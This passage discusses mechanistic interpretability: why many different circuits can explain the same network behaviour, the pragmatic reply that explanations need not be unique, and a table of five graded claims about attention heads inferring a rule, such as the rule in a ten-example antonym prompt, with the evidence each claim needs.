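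The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because two circuits that differ by one unimportant edge count as two. The task also has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four functions at once, and language models learn far more than four. But nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large models, and the variation between seeds in head gating suggests that it doesn't. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't convincingly solve the problem, because a mechanism with one more neuron isn't necessarily wrong.

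One reply is that explanations don't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it helps predict or control a system. They also point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but give the same predictions. On this view, a subgraph is useful if it predicts what happens when researchers intervene on it, or if it suggests what to test next. For example, the function-induction heads that Ye and colleagues found on off-by-one addition led to successful predictions about other shifted tasks.

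This is a strong reply for many purposes. Someone who wants to stop a model from learning from examples only needs a mask that reliably does so, even if another mask would work too. But the reply doesn't justify calling a subgraph *the* mechanism, and it doesn't help someone who wants to be sure that an ability is gone, since another circuit might still provide it. If two explanations fit the results of every intervention so far, the natural next step is to look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

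### Five claims and their tests

The phrase "these heads infer the rule" can express several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The table lists these claims roughly from weakest to strongest, illustrated with the ten-example antonym prompt.

| Claim about a set of heads | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| **Correlated:** their activity differs between the two prompts. | The difference recurs with new words and with prompts matched for length and format. |
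| **Necessary:** the model needs them after ten examples. | Closing them breaks the task, closing equally many other heads doesn't, and reopening them restores it. The model still fails in other layouts and when the score ignores format. |
| **Specific:** they matter more to inferring rules from examples than to other sub-tasks. | There is a clear specificity gap, the effect appears for several operations in a factorial design, and it remains after closing possible backups on the retained variant. |
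| **Carry a named variable:** their outputs represent the rule. | Swapping in their outputs from English–French examples makes the model translate the new word, giving neither the antonym nor the answer to the other prompt. |
| **Implement an algorithm:** they compute the rule through stated steps. | Swaps at each step have the predicted effects on new inputs, and rival algorithms that make different predictions fail. |

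A set of heads can fail an earlier test and pass a later one. Heads may carry the rule even if the model can do without them because other parts can take over, so failing the test of necessity doesn't prove that they do nothing. Heads can also pass the earlier tests and fail a later one. Those that handle long, repetitive prompts might pass the test of necessity, and even look fairly specific, but swapping their outputs wouldn't turn an antonym into a translation.
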